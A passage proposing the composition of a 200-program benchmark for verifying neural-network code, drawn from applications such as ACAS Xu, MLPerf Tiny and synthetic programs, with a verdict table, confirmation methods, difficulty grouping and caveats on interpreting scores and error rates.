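One reasonable benchmark would combine 80 programs from applications, 60 from MLPerf Tiny and 60 synthetic ones. "Unconfirmed" in the table means that neural network verifiers have proved the property over the real numbers, but nobody has proved it for the code.

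| Source | Programs | Unsafe | Safe | Safe, unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN's cooling-tower controller | 30 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Remaining-useful-life predictor | 30 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| ACAS Xu | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| MLPerf Tiny: overflow of running totals | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| MLPerf Tiny: robustness and agreement with the reference | 40 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Synthetic: logical formulas | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
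| Synthetic: paired neurons | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Synthetic: hidden counterexamples | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 55 | 45 |

Applications get the largest share because only they supply properties that someone cares about. A larger share would add little at present, since few suitable applications are public and more properties of the same networks would be very similar. MLPerf Tiny contributes 8-bit arithmetic and the convolutional code that companies run. The synthetic programs supply 30 of the 55 confirmed "safe" verdicts, which the builder needs to recognize false alarms. The exact numbers are a matter of judgement, and a builder with two willing industrial partners should shift them towards applications.

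The builder can establish the controller's verdicts by running its code on all 273,921 inputs. The builder can confirm the other unsafe verdicts by replaying a counterexample for each, and the remaining safe ones by arithmetic or from how the programs were constructed. Results on the 45 unconfirmed programs belong in a separate column. If a tool finds a counterexample to one of them and it replays correctly, that program is relabeled as unsafe.

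The biggest practical problem is that most of the complete networks from ACAS Xu, the predictor and MLPerf Tiny would probably be too hard for any tool, given the size limits that Manino and colleagues found. The builder therefore needs easier versions, such as a single layer, the first two layers, or the whole network with all but one input fixed. Isolating a layer keeps the application's code but loses its requirement, because the requirement concerns the whole network.

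After a trial run, the builder could apply Kaulen's proportions, which would give 40 programs in each of the two easier groups and 60 in each of the two harder ones. The fastest of several tools should determine each program's group, so that difficulty doesn't depend on a single tool. The trial run needs processor time on top of the 400 hours. The builder could publish 100 programs and keep the other 100 private until the developers have submitted their tools, to limit tuning.

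Evaluations should report a separate score for each source. If one tool solves only the 60 synthetic programs, and another solves 40 programs from applications and 20 from MLPerf Tiny, both have solved 30% of the suite, but the second is far more useful to a company.

The suite would show which kinds of program a tool can handle and how often it is wrong on programs whose correct answer is certain. If a tool correctly reports all 100 unsafe programs, and they were a random sample of similar problems, its true error rate could still be almost 3%, because a tool with a 3% error rate would have about a 5% chance of getting all 100 right (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If it returns a verdict on only 20 of them, and all 20 are correct, its true error rate could be about 14%.

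The 80 application programs come from only three applications, none of which is known to use the exact network of a finished product. A score of 50% on these programs therefore would not mean that a tool can verify half of the properties that industry needs to verify. The score also would not cover GPU code, closed vendor libraries or changes that a compiler makes after verification.
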